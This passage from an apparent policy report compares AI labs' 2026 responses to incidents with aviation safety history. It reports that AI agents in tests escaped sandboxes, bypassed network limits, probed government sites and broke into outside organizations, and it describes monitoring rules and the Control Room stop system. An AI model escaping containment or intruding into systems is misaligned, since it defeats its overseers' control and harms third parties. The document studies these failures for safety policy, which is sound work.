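OpenAI may not have noticed everything. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of its best models and its largest RL training runs, and didn't monitor other work with the same models. But it also had some evidence that it didn't act on, and it paused nothing until after the break-in at another company. This delay fits the claim well.

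Outsiders know less about those early weeks than about the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study only what happened between July 7 and July 13. Their 91-page analysis therefore couldn't establish who at OpenAI had seen the earlier signs or why nobody stopped the tests.

### The August pause

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed its research projects one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

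On August 18, OpenAI announced a larger change in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had set a two-week pause in RL training for its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned RL run while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. The large run began on August 28, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*. Fortune called the pause the first time OpenAI had halted any part of its development over safety concerns.

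OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the breach and because it had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Astra had played no part in the attack. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," although the attack had made them more urgent. Three weeks later, Fortune reported that OpenAI said it had paused some training in response to the attack and had tightened security further because of Astra.

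The restrictions on research clusters came straight after the breach. OpenAI didn't decide that Astra might be critical until August 7, so Astra can't easily explain those first restrictions.

The RL pause is harder to attribute to one cause. OpenAI wrote about it in the past tense on August 18, which suggests that it began no later than August 4. But ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described it as upcoming. Even the earlier date wouldn't rule out Astra as a cause, since managers may have seen worrying test results before the formal decision. Most likely, the breach started the slowdown and Astra made it longer and stricter. If so, a warning caused part of the slowdown that the claim attributes to undeniable harm.

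### September's near miss

OpenAI's new monitoring rules were meant to detect any further escape quickly. When the system flagged a probable breach of an important security boundary, it would alert the safety, security and research teams. If they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they were expected to pause the work.

On September 20, a research model in training bypassed the limits on its network access and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If true, OpenAI missed its own deadline by a wide margin about a month after announcing it.

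No outsider is known to have been harmed, so this was a near miss. Yet OpenAI responded more broadly than in August, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

Sources disagree about when this second pause began, which affects its likely cause. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, relayed OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which implies that the company stopped training on September 20, as soon as it knew of the escape. But *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED, dated the decision to September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. That would make the pause six days long and bad publicity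 a more plausible cause.

Both accounts could be true if OpenAI stopped the affected run at once and the rest of the work five days later. In that case the near miss was enough to stop one run, but public embarrassment may have been needed to stop the rest. Minutes of the decision would settle this, but OpenAI has not published any.

A near miss might also matter more to a company that has recently had an incident. Before July, an agent escaping from a test could look like a technical nuisance, but afterwards OpenAI's managers knew how such an escape could end and had told the public they were fixing the problem. This qualifies the claim about undeniable harm, since harm may lead a company to take later events more seriously even when they harm nobody.

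### What OpenAI changed afterward

When OpenAI resumed training, it barred its frontier models from the internet. After July it had kept a few connections for purposes such as recording results and checking identities. It then used AI agents to search those services for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every one, Business Standard reported. METR and Redwood Research found several more in OpenAI's internal systems. The company intends to keep the ban until it considers its safeguards adequate.

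This is a larger concession than a short pause, because OpenAI now has to train models without live internet access even though they will work online for customers. It can imitate websites inside a closed environment, but that takes work, and the imitations will leave things out.

OpenAI also began to require a written argument for continuing. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, says that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that it is hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors.

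By November OpenAI had built part of this into its computer systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI now uses across its research infrastructure. Every research job that runs agents must be linked to an approved safety case. The job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue. If Control Room breaks down, all these checks fail.

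Control Room can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order to stop a job. But according to California, the two hours lost in September passed before anyone gave such an order. The new system will help with such a delay only if OpenAI lets its automatic monitors stop a job without waiting for a person. Raj reported that the monitors can send the order themselves, but did not report how readily they do so.

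OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out a sequence of safety reviews from research through internal use to release, overseen by a board committee. The company concedes that the extra evidence it now requires will slow its releases. Outsiders would learn more from how often reviewers reject a safety case, because a company can require approval for every job and still approve every one.

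### What the changes cost

OpenAI said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." It gave no sum in dollars.

Monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing used for the inference it covers, which is much less than a fifth of all OpenAI's computing. If a quarter of the company's computing went to monitored inference, for example, the extra load would be 5 percent of the total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described dedicating a fifth of an advanced cluster to policing models, which would be true only if the cluster ran nothing but monitored models. The article also reported OpenAI's assurance that it would not pass the cost directly to customers, in which case the cost will reduce OpenAI's profits.

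Monitoring may eventually cost more than the pauses, because OpenAI will pay for it for as long as the company trains models this way, rather than for two weeks. The expense also grows with the amount of work monitored. In August, OpenAI extended the requirement beyond training and evaluation to all use of Astra with tools.

The total delay is hard to calculate because the August pause and the hold on the largest run overlapped, and OpenAI has not published when that run would otherwise have begun. Many smaller research projects also stayed on hold until staff had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so the capability projects probably waited longest.

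The pauses hurt sales of existing products less. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on September 3, six days after starting the run it had held back. The pauses mostly put OpenAI's future lead at risk and took little from the current quarter's profits. They still count as safety shifts because the company gave up research time and computing power that it could have used to build its next products.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

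Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had broken into three organizations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. It announced its response in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company halted cyber evaluations run by outside organizations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. By late November it was also moving well over a hundred people to safety and security work. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

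In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had entered another organization's system. Meta blamed an independent testing company for setting up the test wrongly (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. It is unclear whether the incident was related to the delay.

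| Company and event | Victim | Who disclosed it | How soon | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 days after the attack ended, then 8 | Two-week RL pause; largest run held until August 28; wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | None known | OpenAI | About 5 days | Training of the most capable models stopped until October 1, then resumed without internet access |
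| Anthropic, from April | Three organizations | Anthropic | Over three months for the earliest tests | Outside cyber evaluations halted; riskier RL environments paused; staff moved to safety and security |
| Meta, by early August | One outside organization | Meta | Unclear | A later model delay, with no clear link to the incident |

Google's models also entered outside companies' systems during tests. The table leaves out Google because its row would have no firm dates or documented response to compare.

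### Why the responses differed

All the companies in the table had outside victims, so that can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic visibly did more than Meta. An outside victim may explain why OpenAI kept going when its agents misbehaved internally but stopped when they broke into Hugging Face. But if California's account is right, the Australian government was also an outside victim, and OpenAI announced no pause in June. The company may not have known about it at the time.

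Publicity fits OpenAI's conduct better. Hugging Face is well known among the developers who buy OpenAI's services, and it spoke publicly before OpenAI did. Anthropic and Meta announced their own incidents, so they could choose the timing and wording. Anthropic still paused some of its work, although no victim had forced the news out. Its disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, when reporters were already asking about runaway agents, and the company may have expected the facts to emerge anyway.

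Companies also seem to respond more strongly after several failures, when they have less reason to hope that one repair will be enough. OpenAI imposed its broadest halt after the September escape, when it could no longer present July as a single accident. Anthropic had three victims to explain from the beginning, and its response was also substantial. Meta had disclosed only one case.

Unlike OpenAI, Meta could blame a contractor. If a contractor connects a test to the internet by mistake, the developer can tell the contractor to be more careful and hardly needs to change its own plans. ABC News reported that only OpenAI's model had escaped from a closed test, while the other companies' models had been given internet access, deliberately or by accident.

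That difference may justify a smaller response. A developer whose sandbox fails has to doubt every test that relies on the same kind of sandbox, whereas a wrongly configured connection may affect only one test. Still, the explanation is convenient for the developer. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer when it finds an open connection has done something its developer didn't want, and a better contractor wouldn't change that inclination. OpenAI similarly concluded that the breach in its own case was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

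Officials paid particular attention to OpenAI, but mostly after it had begun to change. By early August, members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill in response to incidents at all the companies. California subpoenaed OpenAI in October. On November 16, the state sued, asking a judge to order changes and to make the company give up profits from its allegedly risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab had identified.

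The lawsuit can't have caused the pauses in August and September, although fear of one might have contributed. Official pressure better explains some of the November measures. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributed the agreements with outside assessors to political pressure. Control Room was already running a week before California sued, so the company can't have built it in response to the suit.

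### Too few cases to decide

These explanations overlap too much to be separated using the record. The five possible causes are an outside victim, publicity, repetition, a contractor to blame and official attention. If each is either present or absent, they can combine in 32 ways, and four companies can show at most a handful of those combinations. OpenAI's case had nearly everything that might produce a large response. The company also had a dangerous new model that summer and a safety framework under which it had promised to pause. Any of these factors could have been decisive.

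The companies also did not act independently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all made disclosures within about three weeks, and each could see how reporters and politicians treated the others. Anthropic may have paused partly because OpenAI's troubles had made pausing less of a sacrifice and more respectable. Their responses therefore provide less evidence than the same number of unconnected cases would.

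A more serious problem is that outsiders mainly see incidents that companies chose or were forced to disclose. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 losses of control over its agents but told investigators of more than 80. These were losses of control, not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

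The unreported cases would be the best test of the claim. If OpenAI had stopped training after several of them, publicity would matter less than it seems to, and the company would deserve more credit than it has received. If it had changed nothing after 50 private failures but a great deal after one public one, the case for mandatory disclosure would be strong.

### The flattering chatbot

OpenAI had reversed itself much faster in an earlier, smaller case. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, praising poor ideas and agreeing with people who needed to hear doubts. Users complained and shared absurd examples, and on April 28 OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

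The company had ignored a warning in this case too. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. It released the update anyway because its automated test results looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Afterward it promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when test results were good.

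OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering model barely qualifies as a safety shift. Flattery can do harm, for instance by encouraging a dangerous delusion, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to remove a version that annoyed its customers. It could easily reverse the change because it had the old model ready, and no regulator or outside company had to intervene.

Complaints worked because millions of people were using the faulty product and could see the fault. Customers could not see the agents in OpenAI's research clusters in May 2026, and those agents had already broken into Hugging Face before anyone outside the company could complain about them.

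## Aviation: accidents, independent investigation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a clearer test than AI of whether companies change course after causing undeniable harm, because an aircraft maker cannot hide a crash. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, Boeing kept building the aircraft and airlines kept flying it. After the second, regulators around the world grounded it, in the United States for 20 months. The harm was already undeniable after the first crash, but that was not enough on its own to make Boeing change course.

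### From accident to repair

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, must certify an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers on that model. The manufacturer shows through analysis and tests that the design meets published rules, and every aircraft it then builds must match that design. If a fault appears later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every owner of that model to inspect or repair their aircraft.

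A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. A 1974 law made the NTSB independent so that it could criticize the FAA without reporting to the same department. The NTSB publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't require them.

An NTSB investigation led to a system for reporting near misses. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. The NTSB found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines,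 according to the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began on April 15, 1976. The FAA funds it and grants some immunity to people who report their own mistakes, but NASA runs it. NASA doesn't punish pilots, so they have less reason to fear reporting their mistakes to it. Its analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter, then alert whoever can fix the problem. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents this prevented, so the totals are better evidence of trust in the system than of safer flying.

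### Rivals working on safety together

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) that year to meet the target. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described its work in AeroSafety World (2007). Membership was voluntary, but each organization sent someone senior enough to commit it to specific actions. No member could pass on another's sensitive data without permission.

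CAST started with the deadliest kinds of accident, including those in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. For that kind, analysts worked out the sequence of events in ten well-documented crashes and listed 106 possible remedies. Another group then assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, quick enough, acceptable to the public and achievable without a lengthy regulatory process. This work led to eight safety projects.

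By late 2007 CAST estimated that it had reduced the risk by 73 percent, slightly short of the target. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives 83 percent for the fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008, and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes the whole 83 percent to CAST's measures. The FAA's version is more believable, because accident rates had been falling for decades before CAST existed. CAST also measured its progress against 1987 to 1996, which included much of the bad stretch that led to its creation, so some of the improvement would probably have come anyway.

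CAST's projects also saved money. Matthews estimated that they cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and saved more than $670 million *every year* by reducing accidents. CAST turned down measures that would have cost a great deal for little extra safety. Most of its work therefore resembles the bug fix that doesn't qualify as a safety shift, because the members as a group expected to save more than they spent. Rivals can evidently cooperate on improvements that pay for themselves, but we can't tell from CAST's record whether they would cooperate on ones that don't.

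### An old design against a new competitor

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, began offering its A320 airliner with new engines that burned less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, which had long bought from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. Boeing had been considering a new design, but within weeks of the order it decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead. This would be quicker and would let airlines keep using pilots who already flew the older model. With a new design, Boeing would have lost years of sales and perhaps its place in the market. AI developers face the same two losses when they delay a model.

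The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it approved the MAX on an amended certificate, as the 12th derivative of the original aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The MAX had appealed to customers well before its approval. In November 2011 the Indonesian airline Lion Air agreed to buy 230 aircraft, including 201 MAXs, for $22 billion, which was Boeing's largest order at the time.

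The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force an otherwise working aircraft toward the ground.

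Boeing wanted pilots to move from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required it. Fully explaining the MCAS software to regulators and pilots might have led to that requirement. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that House investigators concluded Boeing had concealed the software's existence from pilots. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the five main factors the investigation identified. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which the committee's Republican members called partisan.

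Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were flawed, since a model that complied with them had crashed twice in less than five months.

### Between the crashes

On October 28, 2018, MCAS pushed down the nose of a Lion Air MAX on its way to Jakarta. A mechanic had just fitted a secondhand sensor, which was giving false readings. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

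The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft without this information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

This closely resembles the TWA crash of 1974. In both cases, the crew that needed the warning never received it, though this time the warning came one day before the crash rather than six weeks. The reporting system had been running for 42 years by then, but it couldn't have helped in a single day, and a crew that had never heard of MCAS could hardly have reported it by name.

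After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the tail moved on its own, and Boeing began rewriting the software. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the planes fly, expecting that pilots who had been warned could cope until the new software was ready. Boeing kept building 737s at a rate of 52 a month. Its share price, which had fallen on the day of the crash, reached a record high on March 1, 2019.

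Boeing could also point to other explanations for the crash. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. An American repair shop had rebuilt the faulty sensor, and the airline's mechanic gave investigators photographs of his work that turned out to show a different aircraft. These problems were real, but they made it easier to treat the crash as somebody else's failure. In 2026, Meta similarly blamed a testing contractor for its model's break-in.

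On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX with no known technical faults crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard. A sensor had failed, and MCAS had pushed the nose down four times. A bad airline or a botched repair could no longer explain the crashes.

### The grounding and its price

China grounded the MAX the next day and European regulators followed. The FAA grounded it on March 13, while Boeing still expressed full confidence in the aircraft. Before the FAA would lift the grounding, Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors and limit how far it could push against the pilots. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

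*Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) describes "billions of dollars in losses" for the company. In January 2020, Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion, which covered compensating airlines and slowing and then stopping production.

That sum was probably larger than the value usually given to the harm. The Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at roughly $11 million in 2019, which comes to about $3.8 billion for 346 people. By this crude measure, Boeing lost nearly five times the value of the harm. In the earlier cost comparison, a company waits if it bears even 60 percent of the harm. Boeing ended up bearing far more than that, but a heavy penalty does little to deter a company that doesn't expect an accident. Its managers presumably expected neither a crash nor a grounding when they went ahead.

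### Boeing's reorganization and the door plug

Boeing reorganized while the aircraft was grounded. In 2019 the board set up a permanent aerospace safety committee, and the company created a Product and Services Safety unit. Engineers across the company began reporting to the chief engineer instead of the heads of the business divisions, who had production targets to meet. In December 2019 the board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. A Delaware court later allowed shareholders to sue the directors over their oversight of safety before the crashes.

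On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills the space where some airlines have an extra exit. Nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had taken the plug out to reach damaged rivets and put it back without the bolts.

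Boeing's earlier changes had mainly made its design engineers more independent, and the door plug blowout resulted from a mistake in the factory, so it doesn't prove that those changes had failed. But House investigators had identified production pressure as one of the faults four years earlier, so Boeing had good reason to look at its factories as well.

Within three weeks the FAA stopped Boeing from raising 737 production above 38 aircraft a month. It kept that limit until October 2025, when it allowed 42. Boeing could have paid a fine and gone on as before, but under the cap it couldn't sell more aircraft until it had satisfied the regulator about quality. The cap didn't always restrict production, since Boeing built fewer than 38 a month for much of 2024 as it slowed the factory and then faced a strike.

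### What investors and passengers do after a crash

Boeing's record share price between the crashes might be a fluke, so it helps to look at many accidents. Economists usually compare a company's share price just after a crash with the price they would expect given how the rest of the market moved. The difference is an estimate of how much future profit investors think the company has lost.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, applied this method to 56 airline accidents between 1964 and 1987. After the 34 accidents caused by pilot error, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6 percent in one day and 2.3 percent in two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. Higher insurance premiums explained a third to a half of that loss. After the 22 crashes that weren't the airline's fault, the fall was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.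 Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only the airlines at fault. But Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, a review of this research, pointed out that the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied how fatal crashes affected airlines' share prices and bookings. Across 62 fatal accidents with passengers aboard between 1962 and 1985, the airline's shares lost an average of 1.5 percent of their value over two days, or $12 million in 1990 dollars. Before 1978, when the government controlled fares and routes, crashes had almost no effect on bookings. In 13 later crashes, the airline lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic over four months. The traffic estimate is shaky because it implies an average revenue loss of more than $100 million,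 far more than the fall in share value, and nobody has explained the gap.

Borenstein and Zimmerman called the loss in share value "quite small" beside the total cost to society. If a crash kills 100 people and each life is valued at only $2 million in 1990 dollars, the deaths alone cost $200 million, and a $12 million loss is 6 percent of that. Airlines also pay for accidents through their ordinary insurance premiums, so the true share is higher. Even so, investors and passengers seem to provide only a small part of the incentive airlines would need to make socially responsible decisions. Scheraga and Ornstein were more skeptical, concluding in *Market forces and airline safety* that these share-price movements give airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

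Passengers put less pressure on aircraft makers, because they often don't know what type they are flying on. In the two weeks after a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, about a third of travelers who would normally have booked a DC-10 on the routes studied chose another aircraft. After eight weeks, bookings were within 10 percent of their old level. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that manufacturers lose $21.3 million on average when a fatal crash raises doubts about the aircraft's structure. He argued that regulation and lawsuits can't explain the whole loss. Rose's review found that one case, an American Airlines DC-10 crash in Chicago in 1979, probably accounted for much of this average.

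That case is also the closest precedent for the MAX. McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10, lost about 10 percent of its market value in the four days after the crash and another 10 percent when the FAA grounded the model. American Airlines' shares fell by 2 percent after the crash, which could have been chance, and by 5.3 percent at the grounding. Rose suspected that investors had reacted more to the regulator than to any damage to the manufacturer's reputation, though she thought the evidence couldn't settle the question.

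Money also affects safety before an accident happens. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits, allowing for factors such as flight length. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its expected accident rate fell by 7.4 percent the following year. The basic estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimate became larger and more precise when she compared each airline only with its own record in other years, so the explanation can't simply be that some airlines have better managers, who improve both profits and safety.

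The effect was strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. She suggested that the FAA may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines can raise money more easily in a bad year. If the same holds for AI, we should worry more about a developer that is short of cash than about one with high profits, at least while no regulator is watching either of them.

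### Which pressure produced which change

| Change | What came before it | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting, 1976 | TWA crash and the unshared near miss | Independent investigators, then the regulator |
| CAST's first projects, from 1997 | 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months | A government target and public alarm |
| Fewer false ground-proximity alarms | Reports from airline safety programs, no crash | Routine learning |
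| New instructions for MAX pilots, 2018 | First MAX crash | The regulator, which left the aircraft flying |
| MCAS redesign and simulator training | Second MAX crash | The grounding |
| Boeing's safety committee and new reporting lines, 2019 | Both crashes and the grounding | The grounding, investigations and financial losses together |
| Repairs to factory quality, from 2024 | Door-plug failure | The regulator's inspections and production cap |

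None of these changes clearly followed from market losses alone. Boeing's board cared about the rising cost, which the company estimated in January 2020 at more than $18 billion, but most of it came from the grounding. The regulator created the financial pressure, so the two causes in the table's sixth row are largely the same.

Cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground are the best example of learning without a crisis. They have nearly eliminated one kind of crash, but according to the FAA, data from voluntary safety programs showed that some warnings seemed false or excessive and that pilots were starting to ignore them. CAST worked out what set off the false alarms and adopted two measures to reduce them, without waiting for a fatal accident. The fix cost little compared with redesigning an aircraft, and no airline lost customers to a rival by adopting it.

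Boeing's commercial aircraft division was a member of CAST the whole time, but it still concealed MCAS, because sharing data about known hazards is much easier than revealing a weakness in the product a company most needs to sell. CAST's routine data sharing worked well for problems on which the airlines' interests agreed. Making the MAX safe required a regulator with the power to stop flights, because safety would have reduced Boeing's sales and meant that pilots could no longer switch to the plane without extra training.

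Regulators can also get too close to the companies they share data with. In August 2018, less than three months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA published *Out Front on Airline Safety*, which praised a collaborative approach in which the agency prefers training and better procedures to punishment for honest mistakes. The House investigators described the agency's treatment of Boeing as "regulatory capture", meaning the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. Leniency toward pilots who report errors makes sense because punishment would stop the reports, but it can be disastrous when a manufacturer is hiding an error.

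### Why AI developers may find this hard to copy

Critics of comparing AI with aviation can argue that the aviation industry learns well from accidents because they are few, visible and physically traceable. With so few crashes, investigators can spend a year or more on each one. They have wreckage and flight recorders, and they usually identify a particular part or decision that somebody can change. The same fix then benefits thousands of nearly identical aircraft.

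An AI model can cause harm that nobody notices, or small harms spread over millions of conversations. AI developers also change their products much more often than aircraft makers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warned that an accurate audit of an AI system may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. An airliner's certificate can stay useful for decades, although Boeing extended one too far with the 737 MAX.

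The objection is stronger against copying crash investigations than against copying aviation's system for reporting near misses, which handles more than 10,000 reports a month and needs no wreckage. AI agents also leave detailed records, like the one that Hugging Face's investigators recovered. But such a record shows what a model did without showing why, so a developer may not know which change would prevent it from happening again.

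Near-miss reporting would still be harder in AI development than in aviation, for two reasons. Pilots recognize a narrow escape, but an engineer who sees an agent probing its sandbox may take it for a harmless quirk. OpenAI missed such signs for weeks. Pilots also have a stronger motive to report, because they would be on board if the mistake happened again.

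## Safety frameworks: thresholds written in advance

A safety framework sets out, months before a launch, which test results will count as worrying and what the company will do about them. Deciding early matters because an engineer who sees a worrying result a week before launch has reason to hope it means nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards.

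A company can change a safety rule it wrote itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and finds that all of them provide for updates. Such a rule therefore restrains a company only to the extent that publicly breaking or weakening it would harm the company.

### From a named danger to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps in unusual detail. OpenAI first names the dangers it will track: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A danger qualifies only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be plausible, measurable, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible.

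These criteria leave a lot out. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for research. The damage from the attack on Hugging Face was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst existing pathogens, or if it could make a biological weapon without human help once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it promises safeguards during development too, and says it will "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

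Next, OpenAI runs automated tests, using scores it chose beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker would look for ways around the refusals. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get better results from a finished model. An internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower and more expensive checks, such as laboratory studies.

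The advisory group makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, so a high score alone doesn't decide the outcome. How the group handles doubt can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose two companies set their thresholds at a score of 50, and their tests can be wrong by 5 points either way. A model that scores 47 might really be anywhere from 42 to 52. If the first company adds extra safeguards only when it is sure a model has crossed the threshold, it will launch this one without them, while the second will add them if its rule is to do so unless it is sure the model hasn't crossed. The first company in effect uses a threshold of 55 and the second a threshold of 45, although both can truthfully say that their threshold is 50.

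If the group decides that the model has crossed the threshold, it judges whether the planned safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards but warns readers not to treat them as a checklist, so the group has wide discretion over how much protection is enough. It can recommend a release, ask for more tests or propose tighter conditions. OpenAI's executives, overseen by a board committee, then accept or reject the group's advice.

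In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices* (2025), Coggins and colleagues sort the framework's provisions by whether they require, encourage or merely allow an action. They conclude that OpenAI's chief executive could still deploy very dangerous systems. The text supports this conclusion, because executives can reject the advisory group's recommendations. But a promise that isn't binding can still change what a company does if breaking it would be embarrassing enough. A better test of these frameworks is what companies did when their models came close to a threshold.

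### Two launches with extra safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that the model could do this, but it applied the stronger safeguards that its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required at that level. Anthropic added filters to block help with such weapons. It also said it had added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, to slow anyone trying to copy the model's weights.

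These measures took engineers' time and computing power, but Anthropic announced no delay. Similar filters in research the company had published earlier that year added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run a model, though the version for Opus 4 may have added less.

Anthropic had also lowered its security standard just before it had to meet it. Eight days before the launch, the company amended the policy so that it no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticized the change. Even with the lower standard, the threshold produced real safeguards.

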